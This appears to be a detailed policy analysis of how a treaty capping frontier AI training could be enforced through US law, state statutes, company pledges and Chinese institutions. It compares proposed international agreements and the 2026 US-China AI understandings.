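Suppose the United States agrees to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The president's signature commits the country only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Ratification makes the limit binding on the United States, but a company could start a run of 10²⁸ FLOP the next day and put the country in breach without breaking any American law. To prevent such runs, Congress has to pass a statute that forbids them, an agency needs inspectors who can find them, and the penalty has to cost the company more than it expects to gain.

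### From signature to American law

Ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which the test ban treaty failed to get in 1999. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority in the midterms. If every senator votes, a treaty that all the Democrats support will still need eleven Republican votes.

Presidents often avoid this vote by making executive agreements, which bind the country under international law just as treaties do. Congress approves some of these by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers. Others rest on the president's own powers. President Obama used his to join the Paris Agreement in 2016, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again as presidents changed. But a 1961 law requires either a treaty vote or an act of Congress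 for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a cap on training AI would count as such a limit.

Even a ratified treaty may have no force in American courts. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row. Texas police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that they did not have to, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court held that the treaties behind the international court's order were not "self-executing", meaning that courts could not apply them until Congress passed a statute, and that the president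 could not make state courts comply on his own.

The federal government had accepted the obligation and wanted to honour it, but could not make Texas comply. A president who signed an AI treaty without getting a statute from Congress might also be unable to make a company comply.

Companies could also challenge the statute under the First Amendment. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that limits on what AI systems can do might restrict protected speech. This objection seems stronger against rules on a chatbot's output than against a cap on computation, which applies whatever the model is for.

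### Two treaties that reach private companies

Under ordinary international law, a state is usually not responsible for what a private company does unless it directed the company or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space even when neither condition is met, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies.

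In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket. The US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 and accepted closer supervision, but the satellites were already in orbit. Fining an AI company after it finished a training run would likewise be too late to prevent the run.

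The Outer Space Treaty leaves each state to decide how to supervise its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much more specific, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. It sorts these chemicals into three lists by danger and usefulness. Companies that handle more than set amounts report to a national authority, which passes the figures to an international organisation in The Hague. That organisation's inspectors can then visit the plants. Members must also make it a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction to do what the convention forbids. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none is known to have done so.

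The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000. The law also weakened the promise by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress could add similar exceptions to an AI treaty. A three-year delay would also be serious, since in Gan's illustrative model inspection stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months.

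The American chemical industry lobbied for ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with non-members. The industry, like DuPont under the Montreal Protocol, had much less to lose than AI companies would.

### What holds the leading companies now

No federal statute limits how capable a model an American company may train. The closest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and have a board committee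 oversee the whole system.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties and suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies can therefore be checked to different standards.

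The states have gone further, although none of the laws below limits training either.

| State law | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
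| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Under New York's law, the state could fine a company for breaking its own safety plan, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But the company writes the plan, and it can make major changes as long as it publishes them and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine is at most about 0.6% of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3% under EU law.

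US states are still building their means of enforcement. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases. A month earlier, California passed laws on how to validate AI auditors.

The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a fellow Republican's AI safety bill, and the bill died there. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

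Congress is considering a power that could be used to enforce a treaty. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in mid-2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government could use this power to stop a training run, but to enforce a cap on the size of runs, it would need to be able to stop any run that exceeded the cap without first proving that catastrophe was near.

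The bill originally barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with a Republican colleague, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her colleague had not agreed by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which is harder than getting a treaty through the Senate.

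### Why company pledges depend on rivals

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

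Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Some of its promises apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

This is how a company would reason in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, where each side prefers restraint if the other shows it. A company that simply wanted to keep going could make the same argument, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive a company has. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, but it is hard for a rival to rely on a company that can rewrite its promises this easily.

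*We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, proposes a way for companies to trust each other. Every frontier company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it was doing what it claimed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach terms with China and other authoritarian states. Employees of AI companies have made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

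Antitrust law hinders the second step. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Plaintiffs have already filed suits over alleged coordination. Companies are reluctant to promise restraint alone, and they take a legal risk if they promise it together. A statute imposing the same limit on all of them would solve both problems, since they would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal.

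Amodei also prefers regulation, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. In a follow-up essay, which thezvi reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei sets out five minimum elements for legislation and opposes broad federal limits on state laws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that heavy rules would protect established companies from newcomers. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much income at stake has a reason to be lenient. Other governments would probably trust inspectors more if the company did not pay them.

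### When the government does not want to enforce

Domestic law can make a leader's promise more credible abroad. If a statute forbids large training runs, withdrawing from the treaty does not by itself make them legal. A president who wanted to race ahead on AI would have to either persuade Congress to repeal the law or ignore it. Employees would have a legal basis for refusing to work on a forbidden project, and judges and state attorneys general do not take orders from the president.

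The rules can reassure other governments only if those governments can read them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading companies in August 2026 to discuss regulating frontier models, but kept its rulebook private.

A president can also decline to enforce a public law. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. Days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that order through the year while he arranged a sale.

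A government has more reason to be lenient with a company that matters to national power. Lau and colleagues describe how the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. They also cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

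That month Huang resigned during a scandal, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did. None of this proves that Nvidia's lawyers stopped the investigation, but a president who goes this far to help one company would probably be reluctant to halt its most valuable work for a treaty. In Congress, by contrast, members of both parties used the affair to push for stricter controls on chip exports.

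The government can act quickly against an AI company when it wants to. Its June 2026 order on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. A treaty would require it to act just as quickly when other countries might benefit most.

### China's regulators and the Party

McBride and Thierer oppose binding American companies because they expect rivals to catch up in the meantime and think safety agreements will never bind authoritarian states. Chinese regulators offer little independent assurance of compliance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees public AI services, is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so it could not enforce a treaty against the leadership's wishes.

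Enforcement can change abruptly when those wishes change. In October 2020 the securities regulator cleared the payments company Ant Group to sell shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, then publicly criticised China's financial regulation, and in early November the authorities stopped the listing two days before trading was due to start. In the wider crackdown that followed, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

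A leadership willing to accept losses on that scale could probably make its AI companies obey a treaty, and do so faster than an American president who has to wait for Congress. It could also release them from the treaty in secret, with no independent court or regulator to object.

Local officials may not want a rule enforced even when Beijing does. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that hosted a leading AI company might protect it in the same way.

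China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its regulators also answer to the Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect civilian facilities, though only those that China chooses to list. Inspectors do not need an independent local regulator if they can see the evidence for themselves. Other governments would similarly want direct access to American data centres, because the president can tell American agencies not to enforce the law.

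## Proposed agreements on frontier AI compared

Researchers and campaigners have written several detailed plans for an agreement on frontier AI. They range from a halt that the United States and China would enforce on each other to a trade bloc that would try to stop both.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have published the most complete draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The draft shares most of its articles with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the two give power to different countries. Belfield would regulate frontier AI through four linked institutions instead of halting it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would allow only one international laboratory to develop advanced AI.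 *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a coalition that could start without either superpower.

The table takes the United States as the leader.

| Proposal | What the leader gives up | What it gets | Who can punish it | How it may leave | What happens if it breaks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research on better methods and chips | The same limits on China, and a veto | Mainly China | 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters | Members may sanction it, sabotage its data centres or attack them |
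| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The same, without a veto | The same limits on all members | A majority of a 15-seat council, or any member alone | The same | The same |
| Belfield | Secret or unregulated frontier training | Leadership of an allied project and control over chip exports | Allied chip suppliers | By dropping out of the inspection scheme | It loses imported chips until it complies again |
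| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | All advanced AI development of its own | A share in the only permitted project | Members that control AI hardware | Depends on the founding treaty | Its training runs become illegal |
| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | AI research outside the inspection scheme | Trade with the members | All members together | Leaving exposes it to the limits on outsiders | Sanctions, then an embargo, then isolation and perhaps force |

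### What the halt would stop

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave runs below 10²² alone. A developer planning a run between those limits would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

These limits would affect companies immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times the permitted training compute. Companies could keep using existing models above the limit, of which there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, but retraining one could take no more than 10²³ FLOP.

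Within 120 days, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with smaller clusters could not easily break the ban. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

A cap on computation would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After three more years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, slightly more than GPT-4 used. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions mostly by tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have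 about 5,000 of them, few enough for governments to interview many.

The agreement would stop the American lead from growing rather than end it, although the proposal lists the loss of that lead as a drawback. American companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, and Chinese companies could not lawfully train new ones to match them. The United States would lose the chance to use its much larger stock of chips to extend its lead. China would have the same complaint as Japan in 1934, that the rules fixed it in an inferior position.

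### Getting there in stages

In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues repeated that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They sketch five stages as one possible route to it.

The process would start with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second stage, each government would report confidentially every year on its most consequential AI systems and announce very large training runs in advance. In the third stage, the two would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth they would put the full agreement into force. The last stage is the halt, during which researchers would work out how to build superintelligence safely.

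Since the first two stages do not limit training, the leader could take part while giving up little except some secrecy. This makes these stages easier to agree on, but the American lead could keep growing for years before anything limited it.

Even the early stages may be hard to reach. The newsletter Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* calls only for quarterly meetings in a neutral country on dangers that neither side can handle alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered pathogens. Neither government would have to compromise its security or commercial interests, but the proposal still expresses doubt that politics will allow the meetings.

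### Who decides whether the leader has cheated

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the coalition. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Either member can also veto decisions by the technical staff.

This rule is strict about training, because a medium-sized run cannot start until both countries approve it, but it also lets a country block inspections of itself. Suppose Chinese intelligence finds signs of an undeclared data centre in Nevada. China can ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Council approves, the United States has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the United States is on the Council and can withhold that approval. It can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, because the draft does not require an accused member to step aside.

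Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead by default, and stopping it takes a three-quarters vote of the council. An AI agreement between two countries could go further and let each country order inspections of the other. The draft's existing limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would keep this from becoming harassment.

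The council proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. No member would have a veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection, so eight countries could order one in the United States over its objections. An international agency would carry out the inspections. It would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the other draft the technical staff would pass everything to the US and Chinese governments.

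The larger council formally binds the leader more tightly, but a government that loses the vote can still keep the inspectors out, and the United States ignored the judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The Senate would also be less likely to approve a treaty that let other countries order inspections of American military sites. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that the two countries will have outsized influence over any agreement, and that fewer members can change the rules faster.

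### Protective Actions

Under Article XII of both drafts, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without asking the council first. Except in emergencies, the member should try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before using force. It could then sabotage the project over the internet, seize chips or bomb the hardware. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

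The result is close to MAIM with a written red line. China would not need American permission to act against the data centre in Nevada, which partly makes up for the American veto over inspections. But China would have to rely on its own intelligence, without an inspection that might have shown the data centre was harmless.

The promise not to retaliate is probably the least believable in either draft. A president would face enormous pressure to respond to a Chinese strike on American soil, whatever the treaty said. The president could also claim that the promise did not apply because the strike was unnecessary or disproportionate.

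The council reviews each attack afterwards. In the book's version, a majority could condemn a country that had used the treaty as a pretext. In the two-member version, the attacker could block its own condemnation, so the review would do little to deter either superpower from misusing the article.

### Leaving without the chips

Both drafts have no end date and contain the usual "extraordinary events" clause. A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with the four months Finke recommends. During that year it must also move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. After it leaves, members may still take Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they readily found in past treaties.

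To leave lawfully, the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI chips. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would instead keep the chips and openly break the agreement. The condition might still be useful, because that government could not claim it was only using a legal right to withdraw, and the other members could respond at once instead of waiting a year to see what it did.

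If the United States left the agreement, the remaining members might not respond. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members do not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement. They only have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts by others, so each could wait for another to take the risk of confronting the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that members could add shared chip licences, like those described earlier, or switches that let them permanently shut down each other's clusters. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

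The last option depends least on new technology, but it requires a host willing to defy the owner. American companies want to build in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but neither is an obvious candidate. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* mentions the related idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

The conditions for ending the halt give the leader another reason to leave. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, broadly agree that their methods work, and have good protections against misuse. The Council would have to agree, so China could extend the halt indefinitely even if American scientists were convinced the danger had passed. Extending it might be wise if those scientists were wrong, but few American presidents would want China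 to have that power.

### Inspectors and an allied project

Belfield asks much less of the leader. Governments would first require their own companies to report very large training runs, and later to get approval for them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would help countries align these rules and would check that they enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership.

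Few countries would have to take part for this to work, because the chip supply chain is concentrated. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips are also hard to stockpile, because better ones replace them within a few years.

Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, partly because China objects to export controls and the United States fears espionage. "Agreements with adversaries" come only in the fifth and last phase of the allied project, after it has absorbed its members' remaining frontier projects. By then the United States would have most of what it wanted, so it would have less reason to accept limits from China, the country best able to enforce them. Chips for Peace has much the same weakness.

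The plan could still make American AI safer, since national rules and outside inspections would help even if no rival could enforce them. Belfield says building the institutions may take years or decades, and presents each step as useful in itself.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would require the most of the leader. American companies would have to stop advanced AI development, and leading researchers from around the world would continue the work in one secure facility. A global limit on computation would prevent anyone else from training models as large. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for this limit, borrowing some principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Taking control* (2023) argues that the consortium would have time for safety research because it would not be racing competitors.

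A single laboratory would remove the rivalry between national projects, but it would have to be in some country. If it were in the United States, the US government could send in troops, keep the models and detain or recruit the staff. If it were in Switzerland, the United States would have to hand its most valuable technology to an institution it did not control. It might also worry that a rival could seize the laboratory more easily than a site in Nevada.

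*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes several secure facilities to deal with this problem. An international organisation would hold most of the computing power used for frontier AI, and individual states could also watch for dangerous work and intervene. The organisation's decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, but the United States, unlike Germany when that body was founded, has not recently lost a war.

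### Agreements that begin without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds. Until then, no member would have to risk a confrontation alone.

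Members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. A country that went further towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then a broad embargo, then complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix the penalty for each step in advance, and all members would impose it together. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

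The plan relies on the rivalry between the United States and China to get both to join. If either joined, the coalition's pressure on the other would grow sharply, so each might join to avoid being the one left outside. However, the first to join would have to stop its own programme before it could be sure that the other would follow.

According to the plan's own summary, even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close and was willing to accept huge temporary losses. The coalition would therefore have the most influence early, when the governments it needs are least likely to be alarmed.

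Support for action by middle powers grew in 2026, though mostly for milder measures. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency. It summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. Countries would agree to this far more easily than to an embargo, but a company could still train a dangerous model if it did not sell it in those markets. Some Canadian politicians from several parties went further and backed ControlAI's campaign for an international superintelligence ban with inspections.

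### If one enforcer pulls ahead

Most of these plans rely on another party that can still hurt the leader. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, that party is mainly China, so the agreement weakens if China falls far behind.

In the earlier example, the leader had a 60% chance of winning if nobody interfered, and sabotage had to cut this to 7%, or to 22% if harsh sanctions would follow a failed attempt. If American defences improved until Chinese sabotage could stop only half of all attempts, the leader's chance of winning would be 30%, which is above both thresholds.

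This could happen while both countries kept to the agreement, because the agreement would let them keep using their existing models. With far more computing power than China, the United States could run many more copies of its models to secure its networks, find Chinese spies and improve its other weapons. A secret research programme would widen the gap further.

The leader could also restart quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, after which a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from today's AI, and because they expect strong inspections and determined governments to prevent a breakout. But a state that expelled the inspectors would still have working chips in its data centres, and China would have to destroy or disable them quickly.

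Adding members to the Council would bring in more countries with a stake in the outcome, but each would also get a veto. No possible new member could by itself replace China as a counterweight.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that weaker countries press the United States to design military AI that obeys international law and to be open about the rules its most powerful systems follow. If a superintelligence built this way refused to overpower them, it would not matter how far behind they had fallen. But the US government would control the systems and could retrain them, as with the treaty-following agents discussed earlier. Other countries would need a way to prevent retraining before they fell too far behind to insist on it.

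### Shared danger and early action

Scher and colleagues call the incentives to cheat "illusory" because a catastrophe would also harm the country that cheated. This argument applies even if no other country can punish the leader.

If leaders were fully convinced that superintelligence is dangerous, the agreement would need few penalties against its own strongest members. But leaders must also trust that others are complying. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of building it themselves. A frightened leader could then break the agreement because they suspected a rival. Reliable inspections would reassure such a leader more than threats would, so the veto over inspections is a serious flaw even if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

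Their other answer is to act early. Nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous system, and once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. More countries will also acquire chips and perhaps build secret data centres. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to stop waiting for another warning shot.

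Another reason to act early is that China would be a stronger second enforcer of a treaty signed while it is about seven months behind than of one signed after American companies had automated most of their research. But governments may not be frightened enough to accept a halt until that has happened, and the staged approach would use up some of the remaining time. After world leaders at the UN called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

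### The case against a safety treaty

McBride and Thierer object that safety agreements will never bind authoritarian states, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a good precedent for their objection. The problem is worse under a halt than under a milder agreement, because the country that complies gives up more. According to Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, neither superpower is likely to restrain itself, since each can point to the other's progress as a reason not to slow down.

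Some objections would apply even if everyone complied. A decades-long halt would delay medical and scientific advances that more capable AI might bring. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI for purposes such as drug discovery, but many of the benefits people expect come from general systems. The more confident a government is that companies can make AI safe as they develop it, the less attractive it will find a halt.

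Enforcing the halt would also give governments new powers over their citizens. Governments would track chips, restrict what scientists may publish and monitor AI researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but the surveillance would be hard to justify if superintelligence is decades away or impossible.

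American critics mostly worry that China would cheat, but Chinese negotiators would have at least as much reason to worry about the United States, which has more chips, better models and a record of leaving treaties that no longer suit it.

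## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

During 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By the American account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These commitments are much more modest than the halts and joint laboratories researchers were proposing at the time, and none of them limits how anyone trains a model.

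### The September summit

The talks began out of concern that third parties would misuse AI. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep groups such as criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest models. China announced only a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

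The terms became clearer when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
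| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two versions match except in what they call the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry itself kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters in an agreement to talk, but it could matter in an agreement to limit something, because researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. A government accused of breaking a limit on super intelligence could argue that its new model was not superintelligent.

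The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

### The exchange due in November

Bessent later said in a speech that he expected the two countries to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

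It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. The Korea Times had taken the November date to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models there, since they also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss.

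### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention military AI.

The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC what the leaders had agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

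These versions would allow different things. Suppose an officer launches two hundred drones at a port, and their software chooses which ships to sink. The last version allows this because a human took part in launching the operation. The first probably forbids it because software alone chose the targets. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major" either.

Trump said at a press conference that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. As of 20 November, the White House had not published its own account of the meeting, according to CNA. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.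 The public evidence for its terms therefore comes mostly from an interview with one American official.

That day, the leaders issued a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). It covers nuclear risks, UN reform and oil supplies, and states that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, but it does not mention AI.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

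Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

That statement required no change in US nuclear policy, which had included the same rule since 2022. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures, but it hardly needs to. Each has its own reason to keep the promise, since a government that let software start a nuclear war would endanger itself.

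The Shenzhen understanding is more ambitious than the 2024 statement because it covers many more decisions. It is also more tempting to break, because armed forces may want to leave some of those decisions to software, which reacts faster than people. The understanding is less definite than the statement, since only one of the governments has described it.

### What each promise costs the leader

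Everything the United States has agreed to so far is shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, because the country would have acted much the same without agreeing to it.

| Promise | Cost to the United States | Could China see a breach? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Officials' time | Yes, if the Americans stopped attending | None |
| Warnings about incidents | Some embarrassment and some secrets | Only if it learned of the incident another way | None |
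| Sharing of testing practices | Some technical knowledge | Hardly, since it would not know what the Americans had left out | None |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Little now, perhaps more later | Hardly | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Not until the guardrails have terms | None |

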